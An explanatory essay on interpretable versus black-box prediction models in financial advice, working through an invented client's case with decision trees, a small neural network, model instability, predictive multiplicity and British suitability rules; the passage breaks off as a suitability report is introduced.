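# Advising clients from black-box predictions, and what interpretable models offer instead

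## What makes one prediction model interpretable and another a black box?

A prediction model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person from information already on file. Lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and an investment firm can use one to estimate how a client will behave when markets fall. In machine learning, a computer works out the model's rules from records of past cases, rather than a person writing them by hand. Some models are short enough for a person to read through. Others combine so many numbers in so many steps that even their builders cannot follow a single prediction from beginning to end, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to justify advice based on it.

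Maria, an invented client, is 58 and keeps four months of living expenses in cash. Her financial adviser recommends a cautious portfolio, with fewer shares than she expected, because a model predicts that she would sell her investments if the market fell. Maria asks why the model predicts this. Whether the adviser can answer depends on the kind of model.

A feature is a piece of information about a person that a model uses, such as Maria's age or her months of expenses in cash. In training, a computer adjusts the model until its output fits the records of past clients, whose behaviour the firm already knows. A prediction is the finished model's output for a new client, in this case the probability that the client will sell.

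In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. If a vendor kept even a short formula secret, Maria's adviser would be as unable to explain its predictions as those of a huge model. Disclosing the short formula would solve this, but disclosing the huge model would not make it comprehensible. An interpretable model is one whose builders have restricted its form so that a person can read how it reaches each prediction. Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. For data in tables, she suggests that using few features is a useful measure, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

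Another option is to keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Such an account is faithful if it matches what the model computed. An interpretable model provides a faithful account because people can read the model itself, but a post hoc explanation may not be faithful.

### A tree that Maria can follow

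Suppose the firm has records of 1,000 clients from an earlier market fall, and 300 of them sold. (All the figures in Maria's example are invented.) A decision tree sorts these clients by a sequence of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same prediction. The computer chooses the questions during training.

For that it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity:

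H = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

pₖ is the share of the group with outcome k. H is the chance that two clients picked at random from the group, with the first put back before the second is picked, behaved differently. A group in which everybody sold scores 0, and an even split between two outcomes scores 0.5. For the full 1,000 clients, H = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Now divide the clients by cash. Of the 400 with under six months' expenses in cash, 220 sold, or 55%, so their impurity is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Of the other 600, 80 sold, or about 13%, and their impurity is about 0.231. The first group is more mixed than the whole was, but the second is so much purer that the average, weighted by size, still falls:

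(400/1,000) × 0.495 + (600/1,000) × 0.231 ≈ 0.337

The computer repeats this calculation for every other feature and cut-off. Dividing all 1,000 clients at age 55, for example, might give 200 sellers among 500 older clients and 100 among 500 younger ones, for an average of 0.400. Dividing by cash gives a better result, so cash becomes the first question. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used free software library scikit-learn, describes this procedure as greedy, meaning that it takes the best division at each step without checking whether a worse first question would have allowed better ones later. Programmers accept this because finding the best possible tree is too slow for most data, though newer methods can do so for small trees.

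The search then repeats within each group. Splitting the 400 clients with little cash at age 55 lowers their average impurity from 0.495 to 0.468, because 160 of the 250 clients aged 55 or over sold, compared with 60 of the 150 younger ones. Among the 600 with more cash, the same split would lower impurity by only about 0.001, so a sensible stopping rule keeps them as one group. The firm recommends the cautious portfolio whenever the predicted chance of selling is above 50%.

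| Leaf | Clients | Sold | Prediction | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under six months' cash, aged 55 or over | 250 | 160 | 64% | Cautious |
| Under six months' cash, aged under 55 | 150 | 60 | 40% | Standard |
| Six months' cash or more | 600 | 80 | 13% | Standard |

Maria has four months' cash and is 58, so she falls in the first leaf. Her 64% depends only on those two facts. The adviser can tell her that 160 of 250 past clients aged 55 or over with under six months' cash sold last time. She can check both facts, object that one is out of date, or notice that two more months of cash would move her to the 13% group. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, rate basic trees as highly interpretable because a reader can trace every decision from the first question to the leaf.

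The path shows how the model reached its prediction for Maria, but it doesn't explain her behavior. The data don't show that low savings make people sell. Clients with little cash may sell because their jobs are less secure. The tree is also crude. For a client with four months' cash, the prediction jumps from 40% to 64% on her 55th birthday, although she is unlikely to have become more nervous overnight.

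### The same client in a small network

A neural network passes features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Each sum, together with its function, is a unit. A network with two units between the features and the output is small enough to run by hand. First put Maria's features on similar scales:

x₁ = (6 − months of cash)/6 = (6 − 4)/6 ≈ 0.33

x₂ = (age − 40)/20 = (58 − 40)/20 = 0.9

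Then compute the two units and the prediction:

h₁ = max(0, 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.4) = max(0, 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.67) = max(0, 0.33 + 1.8 − 1.67) ≈ 0.46

p = σ(1.3h₁ + h₂ − 0.87) ≈ σ(0.89) ≈ 0.71

The ReLU operation takes the larger of zero and the sum, so any negative sum becomes zero. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. In a real network, training sets the multipliers (the weights) and the constants. The computer starts with random values and compares the resulting predictions with what past clients did. It then adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the comparison and adjustment thousands of times.

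The network puts Maria at about 71%, so she gets the cautious portfolio again, but this time the adviser has no path to show her. He can't explain her prediction from the size of a single weight, taken alone. The weight on cash in the first unit is 1.5, which is larger than the weight on age beside it, but that doesn't show that cash mattered most. Doubling every number inside h₁ and halving the 1.3 that multiplies it later would raise the weight on cash to 3 without changing any client's prediction.

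Multiplying the layers out gives a formula that seems easy to read, but it holds for only some clients. While both units are above zero, the sum inside σ simplifies to 2.95x₁ + 3.3x₂ − 3.06. For a client with four months' cash, h₂ is zero below the age of about 53, and the sum becomes 1.95x₁ + 1.3x₂ − 1.39. A year of age then counts for about two fifths of what it counts for in Maria's case. For a client with no cash, the change comes at about 47. How much age matters therefore depends on how much cash the client has. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another like this, it is called an interaction.

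Networks are not inherently opaque. This one has only two features, which can be plotted on graph paper, so a patient person can still work out how it makes predictions. Maria's prediction would fall below 50% at about 5.8 months of cash. The cut-off is about 3.7 months for a 50-year-old client and about 7.8 months for a 64-year-old. A cut-off that varies with age is arguably more sensible than the tree's single cut-off at six months.

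The comparison also shows that two models can give the same advice while having little in common. If Maria had exactly six months' cash, the tree would put her at 13% and the network at about 48%, and both would recommend the standard portfolio. Kumar (2026) discusses the general case in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*. A tree divides possible clients into straight-sided boxes, with each side set by a single feature, while a network computes a score and then applies a cut-off. Kumar notes that very different scores can lead to identical decisions once the cut-off is applied. An adviser who finds that a readable tree recommends the same portfolio as the firm's network has therefore learned little about why the network recommends it.

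Scale makes a network impossible to read. Each unit's output is either zero or positive, and each combination of these states across the units has its own formula. Two units allow at most four combinations. Three hundred units, which make a small network by current standards, allow 2³⁰⁰ in principle, or roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros, although most of these never occur. With millions of weights, nobody can write out the formulas, let alone compare them. Labeling each unit doesn't work either, because of what researchers call superposition. As Seet and colleagues describe it, training pushes a network to represent more patterns than it has units, so a single unit helps encode several unrelated things. A pattern such as "nervous about losses" would probably be spread across hundreds of units.

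*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) studied real cases like Maria's among 298,556 households at a large American brokerage between 2003 and 2015. It counted a panic sale when a household's portfolio lost at least 90% of its value within a month and the household's own net sales made up at least half of that drop. Such sales are far rarer than in the invented data, at about one household in a thousand in an ordinary month. The researchers fed 507 inputs per household into a logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum passed through σ, and into networks with 5 and 15 hidden layers (layers between the inputs and the output). The larger network had over 56,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. The networks predicted better, and the researchers accepted that using them "necessarily sacrifices easy interpretation".

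The team did try to interpret the logistic regression, and the result shows that a readable model can also fail to explain its predictions. Each input has one weight, so in a formal sense anyone can read it. Being 23 lowers the predicted risk (a weight of −0.620) and being 26 raises it (+0.588). High 60-day volatility in the stock market eight months ago raises the risk (+0.758), while the same thing five months ago lowers it (−0.701). An adviser could accurately recite these weights to a client without helping her understand the prediction. With 507 inputs, many of them overlapping, even a simple formula does not give her a useful reason. The team also state that their data cannot show why investors panic.

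### Where trees stop being readable

The most obvious limit of trees is depth. Maria's tree has two levels of questions. Each further level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth ten can have 1,024, more than the number of the firm's past clients. A path of ten questions also exceeds Rudin's seven plus or minus two. scikit-learn's developers suggest starting with a depth of three and at least five cases in each leaf. The lower questions are also the least trustworthy, because each level divides the same clients into smaller groups. *Covariance-Driven Regression Trees* (2026) points out that divisions can become unstable deep in a tree, where few cases remain.

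Deep paths can also include irrelevant questions, since a question high in the tree may matter for other clients but not for Maria. One could try to reduce the path to its smallest sufficient reason, the shortest list of features whose values fix the decision whatever values the other features take. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists this task as NP-complete even for a single tree, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large tree. The answer is obvious in Maria's two-question tree, but it may not be in a tree of depth fifteen.

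The more awkward limit is that a small change in the data can produce a different tree. Suppose the firm also records which clients check their account every day. Of the 400 who do, 219 sold; of the 600 who do not, 81 sold. This division has an average impurity of 0.338, slightly worse than the 0.337 for cash, so cash remains the first question. An auditor then finds that two of the recorded sales were transfers between accounts. Both clients had little cash, and neither checked their account daily. With those two records corrected, cash scores 0.337 and daily checking 0.335, so daily checking becomes the first question and every path in the tree changes. Maria, who looks at her account once a month, now falls in the branch where 79 of 600 clients sold. Later questions about cash and age may or may not bring her predicted chance of selling back above 50%. Either way, the adviser has to give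 her a different explanation from last month's, even though nothing about her has changed.

Near-ties of this sort are common in real data. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) trained a tree on half the records of a set of sarcoma patients, then on all of them. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two. They quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave trees an "A+" for interpretability, and then ask how much one can learn from a model that changes greatly when its data change slightly. Google's *Overfitting and pruning*, part of a course for programmers, also warns that changing a few examples can alter a tree's whole structure and therefore its interpretation.

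Retraining a tree can change its structure without changing its predictions much. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), researchers retrained ordinary trees on different parts of the data. The trees always used the two most important variables and never the two least important, but which of the others they used varied considerably. Their predictions were still about as stable as those of a rival method that used the same variables nearly every time. This is awkward for an adviser, because the client gets roughly the same prediction each year with a different explanation.

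Retraining a tree on slightly different data can also change its predictions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained decision trees on records of 6,115 deaths to predict the cause of death from interviews with relatives. When they removed one record and retrained, the new tree disagreed with the original on only 0.2% of test cases on average. When they drew a fresh sample of the same size from the records, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, the disagreement rose to 31.7%. The first test is like a firm making a clerical correction, and the second is like the firm having had somewhat different clients. Simpler trees trained on home-equity credit data did much better, with about 4% disagreement after a larger batch of records was removed, so the problem varies a great deal with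 the data and with how heavily one prunes the tree.

Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, separates two sources of this movement in credit and bank-marketing data. The first is noise inside a leaf. If a leaf holds n clients and a share p of them sold, the variance of its prediction is p(1 − p)/n. For Maria's leaf that is 0.64 × 0.36/250, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The second is that retraining may change the tree and put the same person in a different leaf. Across three datasets, Cavus found that this second source contributed about 7 to 15 times as much variance as the first. If that ratio held for Maria's tree, which is not guaranteed, her 64% would have a further standard deviation of 8 to 12 points, and it is only 14 points above the 50% line.

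Careful choices in training make trees more stable. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), trees that used Gini impurity were clearly more stable than trees that used entropy, and they performed as well. Entropy is a rival measure whose logarithm magnifies small changes in rare events. Bertsimas and Digalakis grow many trees on the early data and many more on the full data, then pick a tree from the second batch that is accurate and close in structure to the first batch. For the sarcoma patients, this produced trees that used the same features on the early and full data, with one cut-off slightly moved. Across six medical datasets, choosing the most stable tree instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% and reduced predictive performance by about 4.6%.

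Rudin is less troubled by this instability. In an appendix to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she suggests that it arises because many different models are almost equally good, and she counts this as an advantage because an expert can choose the most readable one. She also points out that linear models are unstable when features overlap, which may partly explain what happened to the volatility weights in the panic-selling study. On the home-equity data, Edelhertz and colleagues set their search to stop at about 5,000 near-best trees and reached that limit, and 347 of the trees they found gave distinct sets of predictions. Having so many models to choose from helps the person who builds the model more than it helps Maria. If the firm could have picked an equally good tree that put her at 45%, the path it shows her accurately describes how this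 model reached its prediction but is a rather weak reason for the advice.

The usual way to reduce instability is to average many trees, but then no single path explains the prediction. A random forest grows hundreds of trees on different samples of the data and averages their predictions. In the cause-of-death study, averaging 500 trees cut the disagreement between samples from 31.7% to 12.5%. Maria, however, would now have 500 paths, many with different questions and some leading to a prediction below 50%.

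Gradient-boosted trees instead add up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. In simplified form, the first tree might put Maria's leaf at 64%. That is 36 points too low for the 160 clients who sold and 64 points too high for the 90 who did not. The computer grows a second tree to predict those errors, which might add 3 points for clients who recently changed jobs. A third tree predicts the remaining errors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *model depth as panacea and obfuscator*, describes a typical model from XGBoost, a popular program for boosting, as 100 trees of depth three. Maria's prediction would then be the sum of 100 numbers, reached through as many as 300 questions. Each question is as simple as "under six months' cash?", but nobody could hold the whole model in their head. The post attributes most of this difficulty to interaction,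 which also made the small network hard to read.

Bassan and colleagues proved that computers face this difficulty too. A computer can quickly check whether a given list of features is a sufficient reason for one tree's decision. For a collection of trees that vote, no method can do this quickly in every case, even when each tree is tiny, assuming that P is not equal to NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. The check becomes manageable again when there are only a few trees. An adviser with three small trees could still lay Maria's three paths side by side. With a hundred trees, any account of her prediction has to come from a separate method, such as one that divides the total among the features, which makes it a post hoc explanation.

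## Why is a bare prediction a weak reason to give a client?

Suppose Maria's adviser uses the network and can add nothing to its output. When she asks why he recommends the cautious portfolio, he says the model predicts a 71% chance that she will sell, and that it has been right for about 80% of past clients. She can do very little with this evidence, although if she knew nothing else she would do better to believe it than to ignore it.

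A client can use a reason in several ways. Maria can check the facts behind it, since the firm may have missed a savings account she holds at another bank. She can ask whether those facts mean what they usually mean, and object if they don't. Her cash may be low, for example, only because she just paid for a new roof. She can also find out what would change the advice. The path through the tree helps her do all of this, although it is unreliable for this last purpose. "The model is right 80% of the time" gives her no fact to check and nothing that connects the prediction to her. She can object only that she may be among the other 20%, and she has no way to show it. She also can't learn from the figure what would change the advice, because it would stay the same whatever she did with her money.

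Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, calls the ability to do such things "informed self-advocacy", and two of her cases show how it can fail or succeed. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what "red" measured or whether it was a fair way to choose staff. In the other case, the Australian government used a program to send debt notices to welfare recipients. The program assumed that each person's income was spread evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this, people with seasonal work could see why their notices were wrong and correct them, although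 nobody had explained their individual cases.

### Accuracy on average

The 80% is an average over 1,000 clients, and the 200 mistakes may be spread very unevenly among them. Maria's tree is right for 770 of the 1,000, or 77%, but even a rule that no client ever sells would be right for 70%. Among the 600 clients with at least six months' cash, the tree is right 87% of the time, because it predicts that none of them will sell and few do. In Maria's leaf it is right 64% of the time. An adviser who quoted her the overall figure would be relying mostly on clients nobody was worried about.

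Overall accuracy is even more misleading when the outcome is rare. The five-layer network that Elkind and colleagues trained to predict panic sales a month ahead correctly identified 69.5% of the households that sold and 81.5% of those that did not. In an ordinary month, about 100 of every 100,000 households panic and sell. The network would flag about 70 of these, along with roughly 18,500 households that will not sell. Its overall accuracy would be about 81%, but only about one in 270 flagged households would sell. Flagged households are still nearly four times as likely to sell as the average household, and the share of them that sell would be higher in a crash. But a client who heard that the model was 81% accurate and had flagged her would probably conclude that she had an 81% chance of selling, which is too high by a factor of about 200.

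Quoting a probability is better, provided the network is calibrated, meaning that about 71% of the clients it scores at 71% do sell. But the figure is an average over everyone with the same score, and those people may have little in common. The small network gives 71% to Maria, to a 45-year-old with no cash and to a 64-year-old with six months' worth. It also uses only two facts about each of them. If Maria held her shares through the crashes of 2008 and 2020, that is surely relevant, but neither the network nor the tree takes it into account. Someone who can read the tree will notice the omission and bring it up, while someone who hears only "71%" can't tell whether the network has already counted it.

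### A second network that disagrees

Suppose the firm trains the network again from different random starting values. The second network is also right for 800 of the 1,000 clients, but it puts Maria at 44%, which would mean recommending the standard portfolio. The record now supports both recommendations equally well. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally or almost equally accurate models give the same person different predictions.

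Some arithmetic shows how far it can go. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Each network makes 200 mistakes, so the two can disagree about at most 400 clients, and they reach 400 only if they never make the same mistake. More generally, if one model has an error rate of R and its rival's is at most ε higher, then:

share of people on whom they disagree ≤ 2R + ε

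Two models that are each right 80% of the time can therefore disagree about 40% of clients. Larger sets of models can disagree about even more clients. Marx and colleagues give an invented example of 100 cases in four equal groups. Four different linear models (weighted sums with a cut-off) each get 75 cases right, the most any linear model can. Any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

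Real data are less extreme. The team searched eight sets of American criminal-justice records, covering rearrest and failure to appear in court, for linear models with error rates within one percentage point of the best. These models gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of the people in each dataset. For rearrest among defendants in the records of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used by courts, 44% got conflicting predictions, and switching to a single rival model changed the prediction for 17%. In the data on violent rearrest, model choice affected the predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. All of these models were wrong about a third of the time, which leaves more room for disagreement than 80% accuracy would.

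These models were also simple enough to read, with about 20 features each, so multiplicity is not limited to black boxes. Reading two competing models can even add to the confusion. The best COMPAS model predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but the researchers found another model with the same error rate that predicted the opposite. Being 25 or younger had a weight of 0.5 in the first model and 10.3 in the second. Two advisers with these models could each accurately explain how their own model worked without helping the client understand anything more about herself.

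Two models can also make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case and still estimate different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example with 400 invented cases, in which two such models estimate the risk for one case at 9.3% and 40.0%.

If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant, the applicant can fairly ask why the lender relied on the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase that Black and colleagues coined for this problem in 2022, a "crisis of justifiability". Choosing a model at random can also do harm, because one picked from several of nearly equal accuracy may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory of them, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes.

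The firm could find out which clients are in Maria's position, but a careless check would miss many of them. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 regressions with different settings on the COMPAS data, they found conflicting predictions for only 10% of people, compared with 44% in their full search. But *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models came close to the estimates from about two million near-best trees, and that the models' variety mattered more than their number. A firm that varied both the training data and the settings could probably identify most of the clients whose predictions conflict with a reasonable amount of computation.

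Many clients would pass such a check, because the networks disagree most near the cut-off. A client whom every network puts above 90% has no such complaint, but Maria, at 71% and 44%, does. Marx and colleagues suggest that firms consider giving people like her the more favourable prediction. That makes sense for loans, but it isn't obvious which portfolio is more favourable for Maria.

### Would saving more help?

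Maria might respond to the prediction by offering to build up her savings. Six months' cash would move her to the tree's 13% leaf, but the firm can't tell from these records whether it would make her any less likely to sell.

Suppose that what makes clients sell is having an insecure job, which the firm never recorded. Of the clients with insecure jobs 60% sold, however much cash they had, and of those with secure jobs 10% did. People with insecure jobs also find it harder to save, so the two groups hold different amounts of cash:

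| | Insecure job | Secure job | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under six months' cash | 216 of 360 sold | 4 of 40 sold | 220 of 400 sold |
| Six months' cash or more | 24 of 40 sold | 56 of 560 sold | 80 of 600 sold |

The computer built the tree from the figures in the last column. In this example, cash predicts selling very well, with 55% of clients who have little cash selling against 13% of those who have more, but it has no effect on whether they sell. If Maria's job is insecure and she goes without holidays to save two more months' expenses, the tree's prediction will drop to 13% while her real chance of selling stays at 60%. But the last column could look the same if cash did have an effect. Clients with little cash may sell because they need the money for bills, in which case saving more would help a good deal.

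This gap affects interpretable models as much as black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin warns against confusing an account of how a model works with an explanation of how the world works. The tree may even be riskier than the black box here, because a client can easily mistake "under six months' cash" for an instruction to save.

Confusing what would change a model's answer with what would change the outcome does more damage in advice than in credit. A rejected borrower mostly wants a different answer from the lender's model, so knowing which inputs would produce one helps her. Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* describes how even a reliable and fair algorithm can threaten people's autonomy by hiding this information from them. Maria, however, gains nothing from a different answer if she would still sell in a panic.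 Vredenburgh wants people to have causal explanations of what generally brings about an outcome in the world, such as repaying a loan, and she accepts that finding them takes social science.

Even a correct prediction doesn't settle what to advise. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. Elkind and colleagues found that panic selling protects investors during a crisis and that the damage comes from waiting too long to buy back. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Don't Panic Over Panic Selling* (2021), about 31% of the panic sellers in that study never returned to risky assets, but 58% returned within half a year.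 Maria's adviser has to weigh the chance that she would stay out of the market for good against the growth she is likely to give up in a cautious portfolio, and the 71% figure measures neither.

### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think demands for explanation are excessive. London (2019), whose argument Buijsman (2026) summarises in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, choosing an understandable model over a more accurate one leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the disease returning, but trials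 later showed the theory was false.

Durán and Jongsma defend a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. They ask for more evidence of reliability than one accuracy figure, including tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is an artefact of a particular model, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement. They also accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

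Maria's adviser falls short even by the reliabilists' standard. Her 71% may be just the kind of artefact that they want people to check for, since the second network gave 44%. The firm also has records from only one market fall. A hospital can test a program that reads scans on thousands of patients and compare its answers with later diagnoses, but an adviser has to wait for a crash to see how clients behave in one, and the next may not resemble the last. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, regards a medical model's opacity as a problem in so far as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new cases, or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. The first worry seems serious here. A reliabilist can therefore think "80%" a poor reason to give Maria, but would want a better record, not necessarily an explanation.

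Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that the black box problem is as real or as important as most people assume. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. In Buijsman's account, she then considers what people want it for. If they want justification, reliability provides it. If they want to catch discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups. If they want to combine the model's judgement with their own, they need only know which features it considered. This is a large concession, because a bare prediction doesn't include that information. If the adviser told Maria that the network used her age and her cash and nothing else, she could check both and mention 2008. A list of the 507 inputs in the panic-selling study would help her much less.

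Vredenburgh argues for the opposite view, starting with a case from Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city began scoring teachers with a complex proprietary model, and it fired some who scored badly. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to know the general rules behind such decisions and the reasons for those rules, with free help from experts. She does not ask for a full account of every decision, which would be too burdensome. She also limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Maria chose her adviser and can leave him, so the argument applies less well to him than to a welfare office, or perhaps a lender.

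Other critics doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that requiring explanations people can verify makes decisions less accurate when they are open-ended and part of the task is discovering which criteria matter. They think that when people are owed a detailed explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), consider such a right superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to its ends in most cases. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right.

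Trust is probably the better basis in Maria's case. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) base their defence of the right on trust, with businesses in mind. Maria is paying someone to act in her interest, so she can expect a usable reason as part of the service, whether or not she has a right to one. For people who care only about results, Buijsman adds that clients who can see the reasoning behind a decision can point out mistakes in it, and that a firm that understands a mistake has a better chance of preventing the next one. How often this happens depends on what people do with explanations, which is a question for experiments.

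### Human advisers are opaque too

A common reply is that humans are black boxes too. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that no one can effectively inspect human decisions and see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. An experienced adviser may decide what to tell Maria within five minutes and think of his reasons afterwards. If clients accept this from him, it seems unfair to demand more of a network.

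The reply does show that Maria can't reasonably demand to know what went on in the adviser's head, since he could not reliably tell her. But she rarely needs to know that. Vredenburgh separates the motives behind a decision from the considerations that support it, and argues that people can usually hold a decision-maker to account without knowing the motives. Buijsman observes that other people can judge our explanations even though we explain ourselves imperfectly. Suppose the adviser says that Maria plans to retire in four years, and that with so little cash she would have to sell shares if she lost her job. She can check the first claim and dispute the second, even if he decided on a hunch.

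But an adviser who follows the network can also invent such reasons, by looking at the 71% and then talking about Maria losing her job. If he reconsiders when she answers that her husband's salary covers all their bills, the risk of a forced sale was a reason for his advice. If he keeps the recommendation because the model's prediction is still 71%, that risk was never a reason, and he has misled her. Many advisers who don't use a model would fail this test too.

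Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems in supporting roles, where a person can explain the final decision without referring to them. Maria's adviser could respond to the 71% by asking how she behaved in earlier market falls, then base his recommendation on her answer.

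## What must a financial adviser be able to show, and to whom?

Financial advisers in Britain, the European Union and the United States must have good reason to believe that a recommendation suits the client. The conduct rules in these places give clients no general right to learn how a prediction model works. Maria's adviser can therefore use the network if he can justify the cautious portfolio to the people who may question it. How hard that is depends mostly on how much his case relies on the 71%.

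Maria wants to know why this portfolio fits her. The firm has to know whether the model works for clients like her, because the firm and its managers answer for the advice. A regulator can demand evidence on both points, and so can an ombudsman, who decides complaints that a client and a firm can't settle themselves. In Britain, Maria can insist on a written report about the advice and ask for a copy of the personal data the firm holds on her, but she has no right to the network's weights. The firm can question its own adviser and negotiate with a vendor for test results. The regulator can order the firm to hand over documents and to pay for a review by an outside expert.

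### From the first meeting to the recommendation

Suppose Maria's adviser works in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates investment advice. The rules come from MiFID II, an EU law on investment services that Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. In October 2025 the FCA moved much of the detail into its own handbook without changing policy, according to RegAlert's *PS25/13*. The most relevant chapter, the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, covers suitability, the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk.

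The adviser must first find out what Maria knows about investing, what she earns, owns and owes, how large a loss she could bear, how long she wants to invest and how much risk she is willing to take. If he can't get the information he needs, he isn't allowed to recommend anything. A prediction that she would sell doesn't replace any of these facts. Maria may be willing to accept large losses and still panic when they come. The required information includes her "risk profile" as well as her preferences, so the adviser can reasonably treat the 71% as evidence about her profile. But a firm may rely on what clients tell it unless the information is "manifestly" out of date, inaccurate or incomplete, and a network's estimate hardly shows that Maria's answers are any of these. If the estimate conflicts with her answers, he needs to talk to her.

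The firm must also ensure that its tools, including those for profiling risk, are fit for purpose and suit its clients. It must identify the tools' limitations and actively mitigate them, which is harder when predictions are unexplained. The firm can still do a lot of testing without understanding how the network works. It can compare predictions with what clients did, check older clients separately, and retrain the network to see whose predictions change. Retraining would have turned up Maria's 44%. Other limitations are easier to miss, such as a relevant fact that is absent from the list of 507 inputs.

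For the assessment, the adviser needs "a reasonable basis" for determining that the transaction meets Maria's objectives, that she can bear the risks financially and that she understands them. This standard requires much less than proof, and it applies to the recommendation rather than to the workings of any model. A well-tested network could be part of a reasonable basis.

It's harder for the network to carry the whole case, and one rule shows why. If Maria already owns shares and the adviser wants her to sell some of them to buy safer investments, the firm must analyse the costs and benefits of the switch. It must be reasonably able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater. Suppose switching would cost Maria £3,500 in charges and lost growth, and would save her £6,000 if she would otherwise have sold in a panic. To keep the sum simple, suppose too that a market fall is certain and that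 the cautious portfolio would stop her selling. If p is her chance of selling in the standard portfolio, the switch is worthwhile when:

£6,000 × p > £3,500, or p > 58%

The switch passes at 71%, where the expected saving is £4,260, but fails at the second network's 44%, where it is £2,640. The firm's demonstration therefore depends on which of two equally accurate networks it kept. The tree's 64% passes by only £340. It is about six points above the break-even, and on Cavus's figures retraining could easily move it by more than that. An adviser who wants a stronger case needs benefits that don't depend on the prediction, such as a lower risk that Maria would have to sell at a bad time to pay a bill.

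### Maria's suitability paragraph, written twice

The adviser then has to put his reasons in writing. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, a section of the EU regulation that supplements MiFID II, requires a report to each retail client who receives investment advice. The report must outline the advice and explain how it suits the client, given her investment term, knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. Britain inherited this requirement. For some business outside MiFID, such as advice on personal pensions, the FCA's *COBS 9.4 Suitability reports* requires a report when the client acts on a personal recommendation.

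If the firm uses the tree, the central paragraph of Maria's report could read:

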